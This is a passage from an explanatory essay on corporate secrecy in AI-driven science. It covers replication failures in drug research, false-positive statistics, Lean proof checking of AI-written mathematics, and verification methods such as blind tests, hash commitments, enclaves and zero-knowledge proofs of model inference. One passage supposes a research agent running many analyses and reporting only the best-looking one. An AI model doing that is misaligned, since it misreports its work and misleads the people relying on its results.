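Hammersley worries more about access. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, which gives their researchers a head start that no university can match. It also makes claims about a model's reliability very hard to check. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 came from an unreleased model, so outsiders could read the proofs but could not test how often the model fails on new problems.

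### Why keep it secret?

The obvious reason for Isomorphic to withhold its method is money. The company has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), and publishing the method would let competitors benefit from that investment. Endpoints News lists Chai Discovery's Chai-2, Nabla Bio's JAM and Iambic's NeuralPLexer3 among the other drug-discovery models that companies have kept proprietary.

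Patents are a poor substitute for secrecy here, even apart from the question of who the inventor is. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, the law student Sidney Wright cites *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, in which a company could not patent applying machine learning to a familiar task because it had not improved the machine learning itself. Wright adds that a patent can take years, by which time the technology may be out of date, and that much of what gives an AI company its edge, such as training data and knowledge of what failed, cannot be patented.

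Wright also cites a 25 per cent rise in US trade-secret cases within a year of the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and an annual total that has since passed 1,200. These numbers are weak evidence about AI. The rise came long before companies had AI research agents, and some of it probably reflects the new right to sue in federal court. The figures also leave out secrets that companies successfully kept, since the lawsuits concern secrets that somebody allegedly stole.

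### Why publish at all?

A company gets no credit for results it doesn't disclose. The day after Isomorphic's announcement, its competitor Deep Origin (2026) congratulated it on matching a level of performance that Deep Origin said it had shown at a conference in Copenhagen the previous August. That may be true, but a conference talk about a private system is weak evidence that Deep Origin got there first, and it had to make its case in a press release.

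Publication also attracts customers and investors, and a company can get much of this benefit while opening very few layers. Isomorphic's report showed drug companies what its engine could do but not how, and nine months later investors, who may well have seen more than the public did, gave it another $5 billion. A more open company can raise money too. Boltz, the company behind Boltz-2, wants leading models to stay accessible to scientists and sells software built around them. It raised far less than Isomorphic, $110 million in 2026, according to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*.

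Disclosure sometimes helps a company by making it easier to work with others. *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (Boot and Vladimirov, 2025) offers a theory, with supporting data, that firms cooperate more easily and earn more when they patent improvements to existing, non-disruptive technologies. Isomorphic presents IsoDDE as a major advance, so under this theory it has little reason to share.

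Many researchers want to publish their work. Nolan cites figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, showing that DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Zeki's founder links the decline partly to the publication rules, but the timing alone does not show that they caused it. Current and former staff also mentioned low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Anthropic also withholds details of how it trains its models, yet in 2025 it hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left.

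### Has AI made research more secretive?

Companies guarded their research long before they had AI agents. US firms produce around 30,000 peer-reviewed papers a year, a small fraction of their research and development, according to a summary of Nature's *What incentives do companies need to publish research?*. Amazon, with a research and development budget of $85 billion, published just over 200 indexed articles in 2024. The ratio of roughly $400 million per article is an unfair measure of how much research Amazon keeps back, because most corporate development is engineering that nobody would expect to see in a journal.

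The evidence of growing secrecy is strongest for the models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent. Developers no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of the largest systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Younger companies publish little in journals. The AI unicorns that Ioannidis and colleagues studied accounted for only one in a thousand AI papers in 2025, according to a Science report quoted by Roughly Daily.

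Yet the same developers released many mathematical results in 2026, often with complete proofs, so AI has not made science more secret in every field. Publishing a theorem advertises the model that proved it, whereas a promising molecule is a product the company hopes to sell, which gives it a reason to keep the details secret. If agents become equally good at proving theorems and finding drugs, the public could see more and more theorems and still learn very little about the drugs.

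### Only the good news

Companies also choose which results to announce. Isomorphic said its February report showed "a subset" of what IsoDDE can do. The report covered small molecules and antibodies but gave no scores for DNA or RNA, which AlphaFold 3 can also model. AI4Science wondered whether Isomorphic had left DNA and RNA data out of training because it hurt performance elsewhere, or was still tuning the system. The first explanation would matter to other scientists because it would be evidence against the idea behind AlphaFold 3 that learning about every kind of molecule at once improves all the predictions.

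Public benchmarks limit this kind of selection, because a company that reports a score on Runs N' Poses can't drop the cases it got wrong without departing from the standard test. It can still choose which benchmarks to report. Drug programmes have no such fixed list of cases. If a company runs twenty programmes, and each has a one-in-ten chance of looking good in mice through luck alone, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will look good. An outsider who hears only about that one learns almost nothing about whether the engine works, even if the announcement is honest. Scientists would need to know how many programmes Isomorphic started and how many it dropped to interpret "positive preclinical results".

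## How often do scientific results fail when others repeat the work?

In the large projects that have repeated published experiments, between about a tenth and a half of the results held up. The failure rate for secret AI-generated results is unknown, because nobody can run such a project on results that companies keep secret, and none of these projects was designed to test discoveries by AI agents. But the published record shows that many mistakes get past scientists even when they sign their work and expect rivals to read it.

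### What Bayer and Amgen found

Drug companies take many of their ideas from university research, and they noticed early that published findings often failed when repeated. In 2011 scientists at Bayer reviewed 67 in-house projects, most of them on cancer. The company's own data fully agreed with the published findings in only 20 to 25 per cent of the projects. In nearly two-thirds, disagreements delayed the project or, more often, ended it. Findings from prestigious journals matched Bayer's data no more often than the rest.

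Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen had even less success, confirming six of the 53 "landmark" cancer papers they tested over about ten years. Begley and Ellis, who reported the figure in *Nature* in 2012, explained that Amgen expected some failures because it had deliberately picked papers describing something completely new. When a result didn't hold up, the team tried to contact the authors, exchange materials with them and repeat the experiment under their direction, occasionally in the authors' laboratory.

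C. Glenn Begley, who had led the work at Amgen, described one of these conversations in Fox News' *In cancer science, many discoveries don't hold up* (2012). His team had repeated an experiment 50 times without getting the published result. The original study's lead scientist told him that their laboratory had run the experiment six times, got the result once, and published that one because it made the best story.

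Amgen never named most of the papers that failed, and Begley said "the world will never know" which 47 studies they were. To protect results they had already published, some university scientists had agreed to help only if Amgen's scientists signed a confidentiality agreement that barred them from disclosing data contradicting those results. In *The Industry Experience Attempting to Validate Published Data*, Begley (2014) told a White House advisory council that investigators had "often" required such agreements.

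Nobody can check Amgen's figure. According to *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*, neither Amgen nor Bayer released the effects they had tested, how they chose them, their methods or their data. Amgen used additional experimental models, because a drug programme needs a finding that holds in more than one kind of mouse. Some of the 47 papers may therefore have been right about the narrow experiment they reported, but outsiders can't tell which.

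### Open replication projects

Brian Nosek and his colleagues in the Open Science Collaboration repeated the work in 100 psychology papers and matched the original results 39 per cent of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). Some scientists disputed the findings when they appeared in 2015 (Medical Xpress, 2017). *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) cites a larger sample of 307 psychology replications, of which 64 per cent found statistically significant evidence in the same direction as the original.

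Nosek's centre ran the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology partly because Bayer and Amgen had disclosed so little. Each protocol and analysis plan had to pass peer review before an experiment started. The team completed 50 experiments from 23 high-impact papers. Where the original paper gave numbers, 46 per cent of the replications succeeded on at least three of five criteria. The rate was 40 per cent for positive findings and 80 per cent for findings of no effect.

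Even the effects that replicated tended to be smaller. Among positive findings, the median effect was 85 per cent smaller in the replications than in the original experiments. If the same happened to K-17, the imaginary kidney drug, its 40 per cent reduction in scar tissue would fall to 6 per cent.

Errington and colleagues also describe a case much like K-17. Earlier research had reported that more than 100 potential drugs slowed ALS in a type of mouse. When the ALS Therapy Development Institute tested them in the same type of mouse, none worked. Eight had already failed in clinical trials that cost millions of dollars and involved thousands of people.

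Newer projects have found similar problems elsewhere. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (2025) describes the first large replication project in sports science, in which 28 per cent of studies replicated. The much bigger SCORE programme, which involved 865 researchers and had funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, published its results in April 2026. Its teams retested 274 claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* reports that 55 per cent of the claims and 49 per cent of the papers replicated. A typical replication had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting the original effect if it was real and as large as reported.

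These percentages depend heavily on what counts as success. The SCORE team applied thirteen criteria to its replications and got success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that with typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm verdict. A single failed repeat of K-17 would be a reason to run a third experiment, and the company might reasonably object if critics called the failure a refutation.

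### Papers too thin to repeat

The cancer project planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed about a quarter of them. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that none of the 193 was described in enough detail for the team to design a protocol without asking the original authors. Papers left out details such as the number of cells injected into each mouse or the day the tumour was measured. Data were public for four experiments. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of experiments, but for 32 per cent they were no help at all or never replied.

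Errington and colleagues attribute part of this to word limits and a habit of reporting outcomes more fully than methods. A company protecting a trade secret has an extra reason to leave out details and little reason to answer outsiders' questions about them. Even if K-17's structure and dose were public, the experiment might still be impossible to repeat in practice.

Reanalysing the original data is cheaper than a new experiment, but it depends even more on what the authors share. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that SCORE could obtain data for only 24 per cent of the 600 papers it assessed. When authors had shared both data and code, 91 per cent of papers reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38 per cent when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Authors who share everything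 may also be more careful, so sharing may not explain the whole gap.

It also matters which data researchers share. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes 67 teams that checked recent articles in a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58 per cent of the articles from the final dataset, but only 28 per cent from the raw data. Researchers decide which subjects to exclude when they turn the raw data into the final dataset. A company that released a table of mouse scores for K-17 could therefore look very open while hiding that it had excluded three mice with unfavourable scores.

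### Why false positives accumulate

A field can produce many false results without anybody cheating. Tests of false hypotheses sometimes come out positive by luck, and if most of the hypotheses that scientists test are false, these lucky errors can outnumber the real discoveries. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, built his argument on the positive predictive value, or PPV, which is the share of positive results that are true. In its simplest form:

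PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

R is the number of true hypotheses tested for every false one. α is the probability that a false hypothesis passes the test, which scientists commonly set at 0.05. β is the probability that the test misses a true hypothesis, so 1 − β, known as the power, is the probability that a true hypothesis passes. For every false hypothesis tested, on average (1 − β)R true hypotheses and α false ones pass. The formula divides the number of true hypotheses that pass by the total number that pass.

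Suppose a company's agents test 10,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. The ratio of true to false hypotheses, R, is then 100/9,900, or about 0.01. The tests have a power of 0.8 and a significance threshold, α, of 0.05. An independent laboratory then repeats every test that gave a positive result, with the same power and threshold.

| Stage | True hypotheses | False hypotheses | Share that are true |
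|---|---|---|---|
| Tested by the agents | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Positive in the first test | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Positive again in the repeat | 64 | about 25 | 72% |

So six out of seven of the agents' positive results are false, even though the agents made no mistakes, and a single repeat removes nearly all of the false ones. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, also found that, in general, a little replication helps a lot. But the two rounds of testing together miss 36 of the 100 true hypotheses. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, point out that the cancer project left open how well laboratory research deals with real effects that it never sends on to clinical trials.

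Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed with Ioannidis that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but called his proof partly circular because his model allowed even strong studies to count for very little. Ioannidis replied that even with no bias, PPV would probably stay below half for most research that is neither randomised nor large. According to *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022), critics have also said he assumed that too few hypotheses are true.

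The results from AI agents also depend heavily on that assumption. If the agents chose their hypotheses so well that 1,000 of the 10,000 were true, 64 per cent of the first-round positives would be true instead of 14 per cent. The company could also use a stricter test. With α at 0.001 and the same power, the original 100 true hypotheses would give 80 true positives and about 10 false ones. This is practical when a test is a computer run, but keeping the power at 0.8 with such a strict threshold in a mouse experiment takes many more mice.

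### When the number of attempts is secret

Readers couldn't tell how many of the company's 575 positive results were real if it announced them without saying how many hypotheses its agents tested. If the agents tested 10,000, luck alone could produce about 500 positives, so the list would be mostly worthless. If they tested 1,000, luck would account for about 50 at most, and more than 90 per cent of the list should be real.

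The same applies to K-17, which was one of sixty compounds sent to the laboratory. If none of them worked, about three would still pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0008, but a statistician would have to know about the other fifty-nine to apply it.

Agents can also try many analyses of one dataset. SCORE gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts, who made their own reasonable choices about method. According to the Center for Open Science, only 34 per cent of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original result, though 74 per cent reached the same conclusion. An agent could run all of those analyses in an afternoon and report the one that looked best, without anyone having told it to cheat.

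Scientists try to prevent this by preregistration, which means filing the analysis plan before they see the data. Of the 50 preregistered articles that Brodeur and colleagues examined, 42 departed from the plan, and 17 of those disclosed none of the changes. They found the departures by comparing the articles with the plans. When a company keeps the run record secret and files no plan, outsiders have nothing to compare with the published result.

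### Data leakage

Machine learning adds a source of error, data leakage, that ordinary statistics can miss. Leakage occurs when test data gets into a model's training, a problem Pat Walters worried about with IsoDDE. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan connected leakage to a wider reproducibility crisis in a 2023 paper on science that uses machine learning. Data & Society's *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) Request for Information* (2025) cites them and describes the problem as "subtle but common".

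Suppose a model correctly predicts the effect of 60 per cent of unfamiliar molecules. If 30 per cent of the test molecules also appeared in its training data, and it has memorised them all, it will score 72 per cent. Anyone who reruns the company's code on its data will also get 72 per cent, so the result is reproducible even though it overstates the model's accuracy on unfamiliar molecules. To find the error, an outsider would have to compare the training and test data, or try the model on new molecules, as in a blind test.

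Language models can also produce a different output each time they are given the same prompt. Data & Society warns that a second team with the same model, settings and prompt may get materially different results. A failed rerun of an agent is therefore weak evidence that its finding was false, and outsiders would have to consult the record of the agent's original run.

### Don't companies check their own results?

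A company can reply that it has far more to lose from a false result than any critic does. Begley said you need to be sure an observation is true before placing "a $1 million or $2 million or $5 million bet" on it. Amgen's replication team had about 100 scientists. According to Fox News, Bayer had three or four people working full time on a project for up to a year, and it dropped projects that failed. Both companies did much more checking than a journal's reviewers do, and a drug company about to start clinical trials of K-17 would very likely repeat the mouse experiment whatever it told the public.

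Bayer and Amgen were mostly checking other people's work. They were outsiders to the university laboratories, with their own staff and no stake in the original claims. Their record is good evidence that external scrutiny finds errors, but much weaker evidence of how well a company finds errors in its own work.

A repeat inside the company may share the flaw that caused the original error, such as a mislabelled cell line or a bug in the agents' code. Suppose a fifth of the 495 false positives come from such a flaw and so pass the second test too. About 119 false results would then remain alongside the 64 true ones, and only 35 per cent of the results that passed both tests would be true, compared with 72 per cent when the repeat is fully independent.

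A company also has a financial reason to check only the claims it plans to spend money on. It will want to know whether K-17 works, but it has little reason to repeat the tests on the fifty-nine compounds it dropped, even if one of them is poisonous. When a company is raising funds or selling access to its AI system, an impressive claim can bring in money long before anyone has to rely on it in a clinic.

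The company usually keeps what it learns to itself. *Amgen Releases Secret Data on Three Failed Studies to Confirm Findings* (Keown, 2016) reported that Amgen had published three failed replications on a new open platform in 2016, and was then the only company to have done so there. Amgen's Sasha Kamb said there had been others, but that publishing them through ordinary peer review took too much time and effort. Begley and Ellis wrote that some of the papers that failed to replicate had inspired hundreds of further publications and some had led to clinical trials. Checking the papers had protected Amgen's budget, but patients in those trials could not find out from its report that their treatment was based on one of the 47.

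## Can a result be verified while the method stays secret?

Secrecy about the method does little harm in mathematics, as the proofs of Valiant's conjecture showed, but drugs and materials are harder to check. Outsiders can learn much about them through blind tests, hired laboratories and cryptography without seeing the method, but cryptography cannot show that somebody actually made the measurements.

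### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. Taylor values it mainly for Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people have already verified in Lean.

Suppose somebody wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first write the statement and define an even number as twice some whole number. They then prove the statement by writing the two numbers as 2m and 2n. The sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms or a theorem it has already checked. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

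The kernel uses no information about the author, so it would give the same verdict on a file whether it came from a professor, an unreleased AI model or a random text generator. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post by the software company noze, says that trust "moves from the producer to the checker".

The number of failed attempts doesn't matter for a proof checked in Lean either, though it would for a drug that had passed a statistical test. False theorems don't pass Lean's checks by luck, so a valid proof is equally good whether the AI system failed on ten other problems or ten million.

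### 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

OpenAI tested this arrangement on a large scale on October 6, 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes them as the work of an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which means the model made progress on about 9 per cent of them.

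About 45 per cent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. OpenAI warned that results without such code might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

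OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, which fits the warning. But mathematicians had had only a day to read the roughly 400 other manuscripts without code, so the withdrawals are little evidence of how many errors remain in them.

Lean code in the same folder as a paper does not always prove the paper's main result. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with code, Xena found that the code did not state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 instead. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and Xena guesses that the company published before finishing some of the formal versions.

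The same distinction matters for OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. The conjecture is, roughly, that any four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure, the property that makes calculus work on it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also claims in its six manuscripts that infinitely many counterexamples exist, and readers still have to check that part for themselves.

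Mathematicians can check a proof without a proof assistant such as Lean, given time. OpenAI reports that when an internal model disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, external mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Few fields have enough specialists to check and explain hundreds of manuscripts at once.

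### Is it the right theorem?

Lean certifies only the statement in the file, and a person still has to check that it means what the paper's title says. Xena gives an example that looks just like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But the example is stated for natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, although Lean accepts it as well-formed.

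That mistake is fairly harmless, because any attempt to prove the statement will fail. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and mathematicians may credit the company with a theorem it hasn't proved.

Long statements are hard to read closely enough to rule this out. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions behind the statement take about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. The post argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is reasonable because an error in a list of groups would probably make the theorem false, but it doesn't rule out an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

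Physicists faced this problem with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the proof shows that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. A committee of five experts, chaired by David Gross, reviewed the proof in November 2026. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, which proof checkers don't test for.

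The committee could do all this without the model, but it needed time. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Their decision to withhold OpenAI's material during the review caused considerable controversy because other experts could not check it. On November 25 the committee defended a short, fixed delay but said that the group applying such a policy should not set it. It released everything else it had from OpenAI, marked as unassessed.

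A file can also pass Lean without proving much. Its author can add an axiom that assumes the claim in question, or leave in a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. noze points out that a single command lists the axioms behind a theorem. Lean itself has also had a soundness bug, which could make it accept a false proof. The usual protection is a second checker written by different people.

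Some proofs are too big to check on an ordinary computer. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its researchers said took 11 days, according to Buzzard. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to check the proof himself, and could finish only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Testing a secret method on hidden answers

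A company can also prove that a secret method works by using it. Suppose it claims to have a fast way of factoring large numbers. An outsider multiplies two secret primes together and sends the company the product. If the company sends back the two primes, the outsider can confirm them immediately without learning how the company found them. In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia similarly won a public contest by solving thirty of his rival's problems with a method for cubic equations that he kept secret.

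A blind prediction test for compounds has to start with laboratory measurements. An outside laboratory might choose 100 compounds, measure which of them slow scarring in kidney cells, and keep the answers hidden. It would then send the structures to the company, whose AI system would predict "yes" or "no" for each one, and compare the predictions with its measurements.

If the system gets 70 of the 100 right, the laboratory should report a range, because another 100 compounds of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval, roughly two standard errors either way, is 61 to 79 per cent. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 60 to 78 per cent. With 700 right out of 1,000, the interval would narrow to about 67 to 73 per cent.

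Whether 70 per cent is good depends on how many of the compounds slow scarring. If half of them do, coin tosses would score 70 or more about four times in 100,000 attempts, so the system has clearly learned something. If only 30 of the 100 do, a system that answered "no" every time would also score 70.

The company could cheat by making the compounds and testing them in its own laboratory, then submitting the measurements as predictions. A deadline of a day or two would rule that out. In CASP, a regular contest, entrants predict protein structures that have not yet been made public. The 2020 results showed that AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of its competitors, more than half a year before DeepMind published the full method. A similar contest could settle much of the argument about IsoDDE's accuracy, because no model can have memorised measurements that nobody has released.

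A good score measures how often a predictor is right about compounds like the hidden ones, but it does not show why those compounds work. The AI system might have learned that greasy molecules tend to do well in this cell test, and its predictions could then fail for other kinds of molecules or in a living animal. The score is also weak evidence about any single compound. A system that is right 70 per cent of the time is wrong about three compounds in ten, and K-17, the imaginary kidney drug, could be one of them.

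### Sealing a result with a hash

Sometimes a company only wants to be able to prove later that it had a result, or made a prediction, by a certain date. It can do this with a hash commitment. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

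For K-17 the company would take these steps:

1. It writes the structure and the predicted result of the next mouse trial into a file, and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the file's hash somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or a public timestamping service.
3. After the trial, it releases the file.
4. Anyone can hash the file and compare the two strings.

The random number stops rivals from guessing the structure. If the file contained only a structure, a rival with a list similar to the four million molecules the agents had screened could hash every entry on a laptop and look for a match.

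If the hash of the disclosed file matches the hash the company published earlier, the company had that exact file when it published the hash. The file could still contain invented numbers. Hash commitments take little computation and are well tested, and security researchers sometimes publish one to prove that they have found a software flaw before they can safely describe it.

A company can also use a Merkle tree to commit to a whole run record and later reveal only parts of it. A program hashes every log entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single string remains. The company publishes that string. To reveal one entry out of a million, it shows the entry and about twenty hashes, which together prove that the entry was in the original record.

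*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses such trees to check an AI model's calculations. The provider commits to a trace of the calculation, then opens entries along randomly chosen paths. On a small language model and an image-recognition model, this cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds.

Checking only a sample of the entries makes the result less certain. Suppose a record has 10,000 entries and a checker opens 300 at random. If 1 per cent of the entries are false, and the checker can recognise a false one, the chance of finding at least one is about 95 per cent. If only one entry is false, which for K-17 might be the mouse experiment, the chance is 3 per cent.

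### Running the analysis inside a sealed chip

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that shields a program and its data even from the computer's owner. For K-17, an enclave would let a statistician reproduce the claimed 40 per cent reduction in scarring without seeing the mouse scores.

The company and the statistician first agree on the analysis program and record its hash. The company then loads the encrypted scores into the enclave, and the program runs. Using a key built in by the manufacturer, the chip signs a short message, called an attestation, that contains the program's hash and output. The statistician checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and learns that this program, run on the company's data, gave 40 per cent.

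An enclave could also improve a blind test. The company would load its model, the outside laboratory would load its hidden compounds, and the enclave would release only the score. The laboratory would not see the model, and the company could not secretly test the compounds because it would never see them.

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly broken into enclaves, usually with techniques that require skill and sometimes physical access to the machine. Physical access is a concern here because the company may own the machine. Cloud providers already rent out enclaves for confidential business data, so the harder part may be persuading a drug company to let anyone else choose the analysis program.

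### Paying a laboratory to repeat the work

A more conventional solution is to hire a laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. The company sends it two coded vials, one with K-17 and one with an inactive liquid, along with the dosing instructions. The laboratory buys its own mice, treats them without knowing which vial is which, and measures the scarring. Someone then reveals which vial held K-17. The laboratory may not need to know K-17's structure.

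If the scarring falls again, that is evidence that K-17 works in mice, provided the laboratory is competent and honest. Contract laboratories do this kind of work routinely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites consumer-product testing laboratories as a precedent for letting outsiders examine AI companies' safety practices, and suggests that part of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. A contract laboratory has an advantage over an evaluator embedded in the company because it makes its own measurements.

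The contract is the weak point, because the company pays the laboratory and may have a veto over what it publishes. Amgen's experience with university scientists shows that a confidentiality agreement can keep a failed replication hidden. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. Both measures would help here too. If K-17 is useless and each laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, a company that secretly hires five laboratories has a 23 per cent chance of getting at least one good report. The public therefore needs to know about each contract before the experiment starts.

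### Proving what a secret model wrote

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The usual classroom example has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind man. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. A friend then tells him whether he swapped them. If the friend couldn't see a difference, the chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the man that the balls have different colours, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

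With AI, the secret is usually the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. They are expensive to produce and valuable to competitors, so Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, proposed a way to check a model's calculations without revealing the weights. The main obstacle was speed. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, producing such a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, though researchers have been closing the gap over the past two years.

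In November 2026 Anthropic and researchers at several other institutions released FlashProve, a prototype for what they call provable inference. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains, a user today cannot check that a reply came from the model the developer names. A routing service might have switched to another model to save money, or an attacker might have altered the text. FlashProve deals with this in two stages, which Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, sets out:

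1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint tied to one exact set of weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers around 16 million requests.
2. For each request, the provider produces a proof that the committed model generated the reply. The user checks it on an ordinary processor, without access to the weights.

The team tried FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Processing requests in batches on one graphics chip, FlashProve handled about 110 tokens (fragments of words) per second, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. A user needs about 17 seconds to check a proof.

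FlashProve's proofs are still expensive, taking 72 to 94 times as much chip time as ordinary use of the model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. If an agent used $1,000 worth of chip time to find K-17, proving all of it at that rate would cost another $72,000 to $94,000. FlashProve also limits each request to 1,024 tokens, and a research agent can use that many in one step. A commercial rival, Attestable, launched in August with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

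The FlashProve team used Lean to prove that its protocol is secure, which again raises the question of whether the formal statement is the right one. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, its Lean version and the code that runs all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The part that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A mistake there shouldn't cause a sound checker to accept a false proof, but it could leak information about the weights.

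For scientific results, FlashProve-style proofs would be most useful for claims about the AI system itself. They could show that the model that did well in a blind test is the one the company sells, rather than a stronger private version or a team of chemists. They could also support a claim that a model found a theorem without help, if the company released the prompts. But a company could run the model a thousand times and publish the proof from the one run that worked.

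In principle, a company could even keep a mathematical proof secret while letting others verify the result. Lean checks proofs by computation, so a zero-knowledge proof could show that Lean accepted a hidden file as a proof of a published statement. Mathematicians would then know that the theorem was true without knowing why.

The table sets out what each technique proves and where it stood in late 2026.

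| Technique | What it proves | What outsiders must assume | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement is true | The statement matches the claim; the checker has no relevant bug | Yes, widely in mathematics |
| Blind test | How accurate a predictor is on one kind of case | The answers stayed hidden; the sample is fair | Yes, notably for protein structures |
| Hash commitment | A file existed by a certain date and has not changed | The hash function is secure; the date is reliable | Yes, routinely in computing |
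| Secure enclave | A known program gave this output | The chip is genuine and nobody has broken into it | Yes, for confidential cloud computing |
| Contract replication | The finding holds in a second laboratory | The laboratory is competent, honest and free to report failure | Yes, routinely in industry |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model wrote this text | The cryptography is sound and the code matches it | Prototypes and early products |

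Related tools for policing international agreements on AI are no further along. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who surveyed the tools in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judged in December that they were not ready to deploy.

### Opening only the winning envelopes

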